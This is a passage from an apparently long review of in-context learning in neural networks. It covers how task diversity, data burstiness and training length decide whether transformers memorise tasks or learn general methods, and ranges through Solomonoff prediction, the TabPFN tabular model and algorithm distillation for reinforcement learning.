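
(x, y) → (Ax, ρ(y))

The matrix A and the label shuffle ρ stay the same within a task but change between tasks, so the scrambled 3s might be labelled 7 in one task and 0 in another. Ten labels can be shuffled in 3.6 million ways, and there are infinitely many possible matrices. The matrix hides the shapes of the digits but roughly preserves the distances between images, so two scrambled 3s still tend to be closer to each other than to a scrambled 8. A network that compares images can therefore learn any of these tasks from examples. A transformer read labelled images from one task at a time and predicted each label before seeing it.

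### From memorising to learning

Kirsch and colleagues classify what a network does by whether it improves with examples and whether it copes with new tasks:

| Behaviour | On training tasks | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation | Good from the first item | Poor throughout |
| Task identification | Improves with examples | Poor throughout |
| Zero-shot generalisation | Good from the first item | Good from the first item |
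| General-purpose learning | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

The third behaviour is impossible here because the labels are shuffled, so nothing in the first image of a new task reveals its label. The other three appeared in order as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, the network answered well from the first image, presumably because a single scrambled image can reveal which matrix scrambled it. With more tasks, it needed several examples to identify the task, and it still didn't improve on new tasks. It began to do so only when the network was large enough and there were at least 8,192 training tasks.

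For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary classifiers that saw one image at a time. The number of tasks these classifiers could fit grew in proportion to their size, as expected if each task takes up some room in the weights. Past the transition, the transformer could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks.

The last change was also abrupt. The researchers trained 32 networks from different random starting weights at each of several task counts. Almost every run ended either as a memoriser or as a general learner. At around 6,000 tasks some runs went each way, and with many more tasks they all generalised. (With images of clothing in place of digits, the transition was smoother.)

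All of the "new" tasks so far were still scrambled digits, so a sceptic could say that the network had only learned about digits. The better test is a different set of images. A transformer trained on scrambled digits learned to sort scrambled clothing as well as one trained on clothing. In another comparison, Kirsch and colleagues gave networks trained on digits 99 examples from each of several datasets and measured their accuracy on the hundredth, where guessing would score 10%:

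| Images | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 25% | 70% |
| Clothing | 62% | 28% | 51% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 18% | 38% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15% | 11% | 10% |

The last column shows a weak baseline, a simple classifier that updates its weights once after each example. Still, the transformer beat it on every dataset without a human-written update rule. The transformer did poorly on photographs partly because it was given raw pixels. When the researchers first passed all images through an existing image-recognition network and scrambled that network's output instead of the pixels, a transformer trained only on digits reached about 45% on the photographs.

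### State size and the long plateau

A network that learns from its input has to store what it has learned in its state. The LSTM in the table had a state of 512 numbers (256 memory cells and 256 hidden values). A transformer with the study's default settings stores 2,048 numbers for each item, or 204,800 after a hundred items. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures over a range of sizes and found that those with equally large states learned about equally well, even though their numbers of weights differed widely. State size was a better predictor of learning than the number of weights. It isn't the only factor, though, because LSTMs with larger states were also harder to train.

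The ability to learn new tasks took a long time to appear. On 65,536 tasks made from clothing images, the training loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply, so a run stopped at step 30,000 would have missed the change. During the plateau, the network memorised small accidental regularities in its training tasks and got slightly worse on new tasks.

More tasks made the plateau longer. After 50,000 steps, networks trained on too few tasks had memorised them, while networks trained on too many were still on the plateau. Larger batches shortened the plateau, apparently because they made the gradients less noisy. The optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, includes a constant meant to prevent division by zero. The gradients on the plateau were so small that this constant made the weight changes smaller, and reducing it more than halved the plateau's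 length.

The third remedy was to make part of the training easier to memorise. When a fraction of every batch used one fixed labelling, the plateau disappeared. The network memorised that labelling first and then learned in general, even when the fraction was large. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that language may also contain such easy parts, but they did not test this.

### A better score that the network passes up

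Line-fitting tasks, unlike image tasks, have a known best solution to compare a network with. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear functions of eight numbers with noisy answers. They drew M sets of coefficients w₁, …, w_M once and built all the training sequences from them, whereas earlier experiments had drawn new coefficients for every sequence.

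For such training, the Bayes-optimal prediction considers only those M functions. It averages their coefficients, giving function i a weight proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the coefficients can take any value, with the same bell-shaped distribution that produced the M sets, the best method is ridge regression.

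Suppose there is one input, the noise variance is 0.25 as in the study, and the training functions are just two lines through zero, with slopes 1 and 3. After one example, x = 1 with the answer 3, the memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to slope 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 2.4, because it allows for noise and favours small slopes. The memorising predictor is more accurate on training tasks. But if a new line has slope 2.2, and the answers to ten examples at x = 1 average 2.2, the memorising predictor gives odds of about nine million to one for slope 3 over slope 1 and predicts 3. Ridge regression predicts 2.15.

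With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the memoriser. As the number increased, it behaved less like the memoriser and did better on new functions, until it closely matched ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained networks for longer on the same functions. With up to 16,384 functions, this helped memorisation, as one would expect. With 32,768 or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression.

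This departs from Bayes-optimal prediction on the training tasks. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss gives all its probability to the M training functions, whereas ridge regression spreads probability over functions that never occurred in training, so its loss is higher. The proof of optimality still holds, but training did not reach the minimum, and the network was more useful as a result.

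Raventós and colleagues found that the transformer did better than a memoriser that treats each stored function as a small cloud of similar ones, even with the cloud size that worked best on new functions. This suggests that the network does not just have a blurred memory of its training functions. A short training run did not seem to explain the result either. A smaller network, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, kept the same threshold when the researchers trained it four times as long.

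The threshold also grew slowly as the problem got harder, from roughly 16,000 training functions with 8 inputs to 65,000 with 32. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the training functions cannot have come close to covering them all.

Garg and colleagues' network learned new functions of 20 inputs after training on only 10,000 functions. That result is compatible with these figures, because the threshold marks which way further training pushes a network, and a network below it can still do well on new functions for a while. Their data also had no noise, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

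Recent theoretical work finds the same division in simpler models. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks and falls steadily when there are 100, although the training loss falls in both cases. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that more diverse training tasks made a learner with fixed features better on new tasks but worse on its training tasks. When the learner could adapt its features, the main effect was the improvement on new tasks.

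### Bursts and rare items

Both experiments varied the number of tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which other properties of the data matter. They used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, and kept each character's label fixed throughout training. The network saw eight labelled images and then had to label a ninth. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth image's character had already appeared three times, so the network could either copy the label from the sequence or recall it from its weights. In the other sequences, the images were chosen at random, so the network usually had to recall the label.

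To test whether the network was learning from the sequence or recalling what it had memorised, the researchers showed it characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random. A network can do better than chance on these only if it uses the labels in the sequence. A separate test used familiar characters with no matching example in the sequence, so only labels memorised during training could help.

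Networks learned more from the sequence and relied less on memorised labels when more of the training was bursty. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did giving each character several possible labels or more varied handwriting. These changes all make recall harder or less reliable, while a matching example a few items back stays useful.

In most of these experiments, a network either learned from the sequence or recalled what it had memorised. It did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as in a Zipf distribution, where the frequency of the item ranked r is proportional to 1/r^α. With α near 1, the network recalled the ten most common characters and learned new ones from the sequence. At higher values it relied on recall. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with α close to 1, but this may be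 a coincidence, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the best value could differ with other training.

LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks never beat chance on the new characters. The researchers had matched them to the transformer in depth, layer width and number of weights, which left them at a large disadvantage if state size matters most. The bandit and coin experiments showed that recurrent networks can learn in their state, so the failure concerns this kind of data and networks of these sizes.

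### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained models for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. The models' ability to learn from the sequence rose to a peak and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. The decline is surprising because the models could solve every training example by copying the label from the sequence.

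Deeper networks did not prevent the decline. More characters slowed it, and a moderate Zipf skew delayed it. Only a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it, though networks trained with that penalty recalled little from their weights. A developer who watched only the training loss would not notice the decline. The experiments did not include large language models, but Singh and colleagues warn that the trend of training small language models for ever longer could cause the same decline.

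Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning still depends partly on the sequence. Suppose character X has had the label 24 throughout training, and Y the label 25. A test sequence swaps them, showing X with 25 and Y with 24, and then asks about X. At first the network answered 25, the label given in the sequence. Later it answered 24, the label it remembered from training. But it could give the remembered label only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence, and otherwise its accuracy was barely above chance.

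The two strategies share components. The second layer of this two-layer network copies a label from the sequence to the output, and it hardly changed after it first formed, while the first layer stopped attaching each item to the one before it. Learning from the sequence developed quickly only because the slower hybrid strategy was developing alongside it. It no longer faded when the queried image was an exact copy of one in the sequence. Its disadvantage may therefore come from inexact matching, since a little attention always goes to the wrong items.

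Longer training does not always eliminate in-context learning. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found that it weakened after a few million steps on Omniglot but never vanished, and that it did not weaken at all in an artificial task where everything in the context was relevant.

### Fit against complexity

Why would a network learn a general method first and abandon it later? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that training weighs how well each strategy fits the data against how complicated it is. They treat the network's prediction as a mixture of a memorising predictor, which knows only the D training tasks, and a generalising one, which knows the distribution they came from. After N training steps, the log-odds of the first over the second are

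γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on training data. K_G and K_M are their complexities, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. They fitted the remaining three numbers, α, β and γ, to the networks' behaviour.

The memorising predictor has the lower training loss but has to store every task. Early in training, when N is small, the complexity term dominates and the simpler, general method is favoured. As training continues, the advantage in loss accumulates until it outweighs the complexity term, and memorisation is favoured instead. Setting the expression to zero gives the time of the switch. If α were 1/2, doubling the complexity term would quadruple that time. More tasks also shrink the difference in loss, which delays the switch further.

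With three fitted parameters, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs on line fitting, classification and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. It also did so for amounts of training and numbers of tasks left out of the fit. This makes it a stricter theory than a Bayesian account in which any prior can be chosen after seeing the results. Its weak point is the estimate of complexity, because something that compresses well as a computer program may not be easy for a transformer.

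Wurgaft and colleagues dispute part of what Raventós and colleagues reported. In their urn experiments, networks kept drifting slowly towards memorisation even with many tasks, so the threshold may partly reflect how long the networks were trained. But their own formula allows the switch to take practically forever once the memorising and general predictors nearly agree. They also object to the label "non-Bayesian", because a learner that starts with a preference for simple strategies can reasonably choose the general one, even though it isn't optimal for the training tasks alone. This second objection is about which prior should count and doesn't challenge the measurements.

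### A race between circuits

The formula describes only the network's behaviour. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits inside the network in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities.

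One circuit, a form of induction head, handles any chain by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and counting what followed them. The other recognises known chains by condensing the pairs of neighbouring states in the sequence into a single vector, which a later layer uses to retrieve a stored table. The researchers could move this vector from one input to another, as with task vectors in language models. When they pasted the vector for chain B into a sequence from chain A, the network predicted according to B. Recognition is the better method for known chains because it needs a shorter sequence than counting does.

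Below about 94 chains, the network memorised without forming the counting circuit. The circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more of them, so near 94 chains either can happen first. In 64 runs with 94 chains, the circuit either formed early or not at all, much like the split among Kirsch and colleagues' networks near 6,000 tasks. Slowing the circuit's formation roughly doubled the threshold, and helping the network memorise, by giving it the identity of each chain, raised the threshold about tenfold.

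The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to come from the network's limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network generalised for a time and then memorised, and the switch came later as K approached 7,000. Above 7,000, the network should generalise indefinitely because it can't store and retrieve so many tables. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how quickly the time before memorising grew with K. A separate estimate, based on the falling share of chains the networks memorised, gave about 5,000.

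This explains why some studies find that the outcome depends on whether the model learns or memorises faster, and others that it depends on how much the model can store. The study also suggests why learning can arise suddenly. Like other induction heads, the counting circuit needs two layers to work together. Near the start of training, most of the benefit depends on the product of their strengths, so if both are at 1% of full strength, the gain is about 0.01% of what it could be. Small accidental correlations in the sequences strengthen both layers until the loss drops sharply. The plateau that Kirsch and colleagues found may have a similar cause, though nobody has traced its circuits in this way.

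### What counts as a task in text?

Nobody has measured the task diversity of a text corpus, so comparing 8,192 or 32,768 tasks with the enormous variety of the internet doesn't show that language models are far above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't even clear how to divide a corpus into tasks. If translation from French counts as one task, a corpus contains perhaps thousands of tasks, but if every author's vocabulary makes it a different task, there are about as many tasks as documents.

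The thresholds also depend on the network, but increasing its size doesn't always have the same effect. Raventós and colleagues found that making a small network wider or deeper raised the number of tasks needed for generalisation, and Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorisation in networks with wider feedforward layers, the parts between the attention layers. In the 2023 fading experiments, by contrast, networks that used longer vectors for each item kept their in-context learning for longer. A language model has more capacity to memorise than any of these networks, but its training data also contains far more to memorise.

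Other properties of text are easier to measure, and they favour learning from context. Many words are rare, and a rare name that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes that without such properties, in-context learning takes much more training to emerge or does not emerge at all. Text also has many parts that a model can predict only by recall, such as the opening of a document, where there is no context yet. Singh and colleagues suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of language may be why nobody had reported in-context learning fading in large language models.

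Text differs from most of these experiments in another way, because neighbouring passages resemble each other. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what this does to line fitting in a simplified transformer. If the examples are correlated with one another but not with the query, ℓ of them are worth only

ℓ(1 + ρ)/(k + ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the noise variance and k measures the correlation, starting from 1 when there is none. With ρ = 0.25 and k = 2, a hundred examples do the work of 56. If the query is also correlated with what came before it, predictions improve, and much more so with the softmax attention that language models use. Thresholds from experiments with independent examples could therefore be wrong for text in either direction.

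Networks trained on the skewed Omniglot data recalled common characters and learned new ones from the sequence. A language model could likewise recall some kinds of task and learn others, so there may be no single threshold for it to pass. Developers can check this by repeating the tests with arbitrary labels for each kind of task at several points during training.

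## How far beyond its training tasks can such a learner go?

Most of the networks described so far learned new tasks of the kind they had trained on, such as another line or another Markov chain. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer went a little further, because it trained on tasks with digits and could then learn tasks with clothing. Whether that makes it "general" depends on the range of tasks considered. A learner could be general for straight lines, for the tables that scientists and businesses keep, or for every pattern that a computer program can produce. No learner is general for everything, as an example with a few coin flips shows.

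### No free lunch

Suppose eight coin flips have alternated between heads and tails, ending in tails. Exactly two nine-flip sequences begin this way, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If all sequences are equally likely, someone who predicts heads because of the pattern will be right half the time, and so will someone who predicts tails or guesses at random. The same is true after any other series of flips.

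This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged equally over all possible tasks, no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other, so a learner that does better on some tasks must do worse on others. For example, the coin forecaster that counts heads and tails assigns a probability of 1/5 to four heads in a row but only 1/30 to heads-tails-heads-tails. If all four-flip sequences were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1/16.

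The equal weighting matters because almost all sequences have no pattern to learn. There are far fewer short descriptions than long sequences, so fewer than one long sequence in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. If the tasks people care about mostly have patterns, some learners can be much better at them than others. The theorem only means that anyone who claims a learner is general has to say over what range of tasks.

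### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor for a very wide range, which is all the patterns that a computer program can generate. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe how it works. Imagine feeding random bits to a computer as its program. A particular program of length ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its chance. The probability that the output begins with some sequence x is then

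M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The predictor forecasts the next item by comparing the values of M for x followed by each possible item. This is Bayes-optimal prediction where the tasks are programs and the prior favours short ones. The program "print heads, then tails, and repeat" is short, so it largely determines the forecast after enough alternating flips, whereas the coin forecaster never learns the pattern.

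If the data come from a program of N bits, and this predictor always bets on the next bit that has more weight behind it, it makes at most N mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Each mistake rules out programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below the true program's weight, 2^(−N), so it can halve at most N times.

Solomonoff's predictor is also subject to the no-free-lunch theorem, so it does no better than guessing when averaged equally over all sequences. It assumes that the data come from a program, probably a short one, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, but Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, point out that this amount can be large compared with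 a short sequence. A bigger obstacle is that no computer can carry out the sum, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them will run forever without printing anything more.

### Training on random programs

A network might still learn to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. The network with the lowest possible loss gives the Bayes-optimal prediction for its training data, so if those data are the outputs of random programs, the best network is a version of that predictor. It wouldn't have to search through programs while predicting, because training would already have built the predictor into its weights.

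Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with a tiny programming language of seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, change the number at the current position, jump, and print. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. Most random programs print something dull, so the researchers favoured certain programs, which made interesting ones 137 times as common. They proved that the ideal predictor for such data is still universal if every program can still appear. They trained transformers, LSTMs and other recurrent networks on the outputs, 128 sequences at a time for 500,000 training steps.

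Nobody can compute the ideal score for this task, so the researchers compared the networks with a rough limit based on the length of the programs that generated the test sequences. All the networks beat that limit. Larger networks did better than smaller ones, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

Some of what the networks learned carried over to tasks they had not trained on. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. LSTMs transferred best to Markov sources in which the number of past symbols that matter varies. In both cases the baseline was a program that guesses uniformly at random, which is easy to beat, and the results are a long way from universal prediction.

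Sequence length was another limit. After training directly on the Markov sources, the largest transformer matched the optimal method almost exactly on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. It failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, while LSTMs got worse more gradually and the optimal method kept working. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the transformer could not handle position numbers it had never seen. So even if a network matches an algorithm perfectly within the training range, it may not have learned a version that works outside that range.

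### What a good average can hide

A network could come very close to the ideal predictor on average and still fail on particular tasks. Li and Teng (2026) calculate how badly it could fail in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a task supplies one training sequence in a million and is recognisable from its first few items. If the network guesses the next 1,000 bits of each such sequence at random, its average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits per sequence, too little for a developer to notice.

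More generally, let w be a task's share of the training data and η the network's average excess loss over the ideal predictor. The total squared error on that task can then be as large as a constant times

log(1/w) + η/w

The first term is the loss that even the ideal predictor incurs while working out which task it faces. The second comes from imperfect training. Under Solomonoff's weighting, each extra bit in a task's program halves w, which doubles the second term.

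This is a worst case. When tasks are weighted by how often they appear in training, the average excess error is only of order η, and the theorem doesn't show that real networks' errors are concentrated in rare tasks. But it explains how a model can do very well on a benchmark and very badly on an unusual problem. It also suggests that including more examples of rare tasks in training could help. If a family of tasks goes from one in a million training sequences to one in a hundred, and η stays the same, the second term shrinks by a factor of 10,000.

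### A learned algorithm for tables

The best practical example of a learned learning algorithm is TabPFN, a transformer whose designers chose its training tasks for this kind of coverage. It predicts a missing column in a table, such as whether each patient has a disease. For two decades, the usual method for such problems was gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Analysts train a new set of trees for every table. TabPFN instead reads the whole table, including the rows with known answers, and fills in the missing answers without changing its weights.

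In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained TabPFN on about 100 million artificial tables and no real ones. To make a table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects and feeds random noise into it. Each link transforms the values with a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts numbers into categories, then adds more noise. The program picks some points in the cause-and-effect network as columns and one as the answer to predict. It also adds common problems, such as missing values, so that TabPFN learns to handle them. Training took two weeks on eight ordinary graphics cards.

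The researchers tested TabPFN on 29 real classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, the next best method, averaged 0.752. When both methods had up to four hours of tuning, the averages were 0.952 and 0.822. This scale makes small differences look large, and CatBoost still scored higher on some datasets. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest other methods that had four hours of tuning.

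This is a learning algorithm by the definition used earlier, and it works on subjects outside its training. For example, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies TabPFN to energetic materials, such as explosives. None of the artificial tables contained the relation between a compound's structure and its behaviour, so the model has to infer it from the rows it reads.

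Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), the report on the newest version of TabPFN, gives limits of a million rows and 6,000 columns. Versions of the model rank first on seven benchmarks, including one that compares 89 methods. On four of them, the top entry is a variant that does extra computation for each prediction, using a method the company keeps secret.

The results are more mixed on difficult data. According to Prior Labs, *Beyond IID* (2026) found that earlier models of this kind did well on clean tables but fell behind conventional methods when the test rows came from a later period or a different group, such as a new hospital. For TabPFN-3.5, the company added artificial training tables with grouped data, more columns and columns with many categories. It also made the network wider and changed how it represents numbers. The new model improved in all these areas, but carefully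 tuned neural networks trained on each dataset still did better on grouped data, data that change over time and very large tables. When tables with over 100,000 rows were excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks on grouped and time-based data.

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) provides a check from outside the company, using hospital records. The previous version, TabPFN-3, scored 0.792 and 0.759 on two intensive-care datasets, while XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, scored 0.819 and 0.792. TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead on smaller datasets about diabetes and heart disease.

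### When the examples don't match the question

Even when a task is of a familiar kind, the examples a model is given can differ from the cases it has to predict. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models, including four versions of TabPFN. In one dataset, the models were given examples of voters from the rest of the United States and predicted turnout in the South. In another, they predicted which children had high levels of lead in their blood, and the examples came from households with a different level of poverty than the test cases.

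The models generally did worse on the mismatched cases than on cases like the examples. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the drop ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 and was largest on the lead data. But conventional methods also lose accuracy in such tests, and models that did better on matching cases tended to do better on mismatched ones too. If poverty changes how the other columns relate to lead exposure, no learner can learn that change from examples of only one group. The drop is therefore weak evidence of a fault specific to learned algorithms.

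### Lines, waves and their sums

A more revealing test is to give a network good examples of a function that was missing from its training. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) ran this test in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, using a transformer the same size as Garg and colleagues'. They trained it on more than one family of functions, choosing a family at random for each sequence.

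The transformer was very good at identifying which family a function came from. After training on linear functions in which either all 20 inputs mattered or only two did, it predicted each kind about as well as a network trained only on that kind. When about four inputs mattered, its predictions fell between those of the two specialised networks, and its error was no higher than theirs.

The researchers then trained a network on straight lines and on waves of different frequencies, and gave it examples from a weighted sum of the two, like a seasonal cycle on top of a rising trend. Its predictions were reasonable when one part was much larger than the other. When both parts contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic in ways the examples didn't justify. The network also predicted poorly on waves much faster or slower than nearly all of those in training. The training frequencies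 averaged 1, and only about 100 of a billion training examples had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5.

Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general ability of transformers. This is consistent with the theory of Bayes-optimal prediction, because if no training sequence contains the sum of a line and a wave, the network's predictions for such sums don't affect the training loss. The result also limits the idea, discussed earlier, that models reach new tasks by combining familiar skills. This network could predict lines and waves separately but not their sum, presumably because its training never required it to add them. TabPFN's artificial tables pass values through chains of different functions, so nearly every training task involves combining functions. That may be one reason TabPFN works on such varied data,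 though nobody has tested this by training it without the chains.

Coverage is only part of the explanation. In *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) trained networks on repeating functions and tested them on new functions of the same kind, so the training had no gaps in coverage. Each score below measures how much probability the network gave to the right answers, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better.

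| Functions | Standard transformer | Transformer that uses distances between inputs | Transformer with frequency features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curves | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Rougher curves | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Sawtooth waves | −0.16 | 2.70 | 2.92 |
| Other repeating functions | −0.35 | 0.20 | 1.12 |

The standard transformer learned smooth curves well but did badly on repeating ones. The version in the last column estimates from the examples which frequencies are present and describes each input by its place in those cycles, so two distant points at the same stage of a cycle get similar descriptions. This suggests that the trouble with waves in the 2023 experiments came partly from the network's design as well as from its training data.

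### Learning or interpolation?

The evidence is against the idea that these networks only interpolate between tasks they already know, if interpolating means blending stored answers. Garg and colleagues' network predicted new functions far better than the closest function in its training could have, and TabPFN finds relations in real tables after training only on artificial ones.

The sceptic has a good case if "interpolation" is used more loosely, to mean that the network can learn a new relation only when it belongs to a kind that training covered. Most of the evidence fits this description, including the results on sums of lines and waves and on over-long sequences. Prior Labs also widened the range of artificial tables to help fix weaknesses in TabPFN, which fits too. But this kind of interpolation still counts as learning. A statistician who fits a straight line to new measurements also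 uses a family of functions chosen in advance, and learns something from the data.

The hardest result for the sceptic to explain comes from a much larger model, the 70-billion-weight language model Chinchilla. Genewein and colleagues review an experiment in which researchers used it to compress images and sound. An item to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so better predictions save more space. Without further training, Chinchilla reduced image data to 48.0% of its original size and speech recordings to 21.0%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the image data to 61.7%, and FLAC, designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which is far larger than the data, but that doesn't matter for judging how well it predicts.

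Small networks do not show the same ability. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to about 20 million weights. These could handle several kinds of data they had trained on, but transferred only weakly to kinds they had not seen. The ability must therefore appear somewhere between that size and the billions of weights in the models that have it, although those models also trained on more varied data. The failures of small networks do not establish limits on large ones.

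Even so, Chinchilla may have succeeded because images and sound share some patterns with text, such as repetition and a tendency for nearby items to be related. A model that had learned to exploit those patterns in text could exploit them in images and sound without learning a new kind.

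## Can learning in activations replace learning in weights?

All the inner learning described so far was brief. The regression networks read a few dozen examples, and TabPFN, which can read a million rows, starts from nothing with each new table. Learning in weights can last much longer. A network learning a video game may take millions of training steps, each building on the ones before, and a person may need twenty years to become an expert. The best evidence that a frozen network could learn cumulatively over such long periods comes mostly from agents that learn by trial and error.

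### Imitating a learner

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to imitate other programs while those programs were learning. They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, which adjust a network's weights, on thousands of separate tasks. They saved everything the learners did, from the first random moves to skilled play. The transformer then read stretches of these histories and learned to predict the next action by minimising

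L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here n is the task, aₜ is the action the learner took at step t, and oₜ is what it observed. The history h contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards that fit in the transformer's context window. The training objective is the same as a language model's, except that the transformer predicts actions instead of words. Since the learners improved from one episode to the next, the transformer has to predict that improvement to predict their actions well.

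In a task called Dark Room, the agent starts at the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 steps to find a hidden goal. It knows only its own coordinates and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. The goal stays in the same place across episodes, so a good agent searches for it once and then goes straight back. In a harder version, the agent has to find a hidden key and then a hidden door. This gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them occurred in training. In a third environment, the agent has to find a hidden platform in a three-dimensional water maze, which it sees as images.

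With its weights frozen, the transformer learned new tasks in all three environments. On the grids it eventually matched an RL² network that had trained directly on reward for a billion steps, and in the water maze it came within 13% of RL²'s performance. It needed a context window of two to four episodes to perform this well. A transformer trained to imitate only experts mostly failed to explore or improve.

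The transformer also learned in fewer steps than the algorithms it had imitated. Those algorithms ran many copies of an agent in parallel and pooled their experience, so each copy improved faster than it could have from its own experience alone. The researchers saved each copy's history separately, and the transformer learned from these histories to improve at the faster rate. Keeping only every tenth episode of a history had a similar effect. The original algorithms still reached slightly higher final scores.

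### A simpler explanation

Sam Marks argued in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* that a much cruder rule could produce these results. The Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so an agent can wander until an episode ends in a reward, then keep returning to that spot. This would also explain why the transformer trained on experts failed. Experts nearly always reach the goal, so their histories contain almost no examples of what to do after a failure.

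The small grid makes this explanation plausible. No cell is more than eight steps from the centre, so one success gives the agent all the information it needs. A test on ten-armed bandits is a little harder to explain this way. The rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms in training and mostly on even-numbered arms in the test, yet the transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had imitated. But returning to an arm that gave a reward is also a simple rule. Marks said he would be convinced if an agent trained on Dark Room could learn a really different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

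Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has suggested another test, which is to cut off the recorded histories well before the teacher masters the task and see whether the student improves beyond anything it saw. A student that had learned only the teacher's strategies would stop improving at about the teacher's last recorded level, whereas one that had learned the learning algorithm would continue. Byrnes found no such result in the three papers of this kind that he read. A commenter on his essay reported a small step in that direction, in which an LSTM trained to imitate UCB for 50 pulls kept learning up to the 100th pull in use.

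Later researchers also found practical limits. In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) write that the computation needed for attention over long histories had restricted the method to simple environments with short episodes. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) report that it needs large, carefully prepared datasets and can be unstable, because in-context learning may fade as training continues.

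### Adapting within minutes

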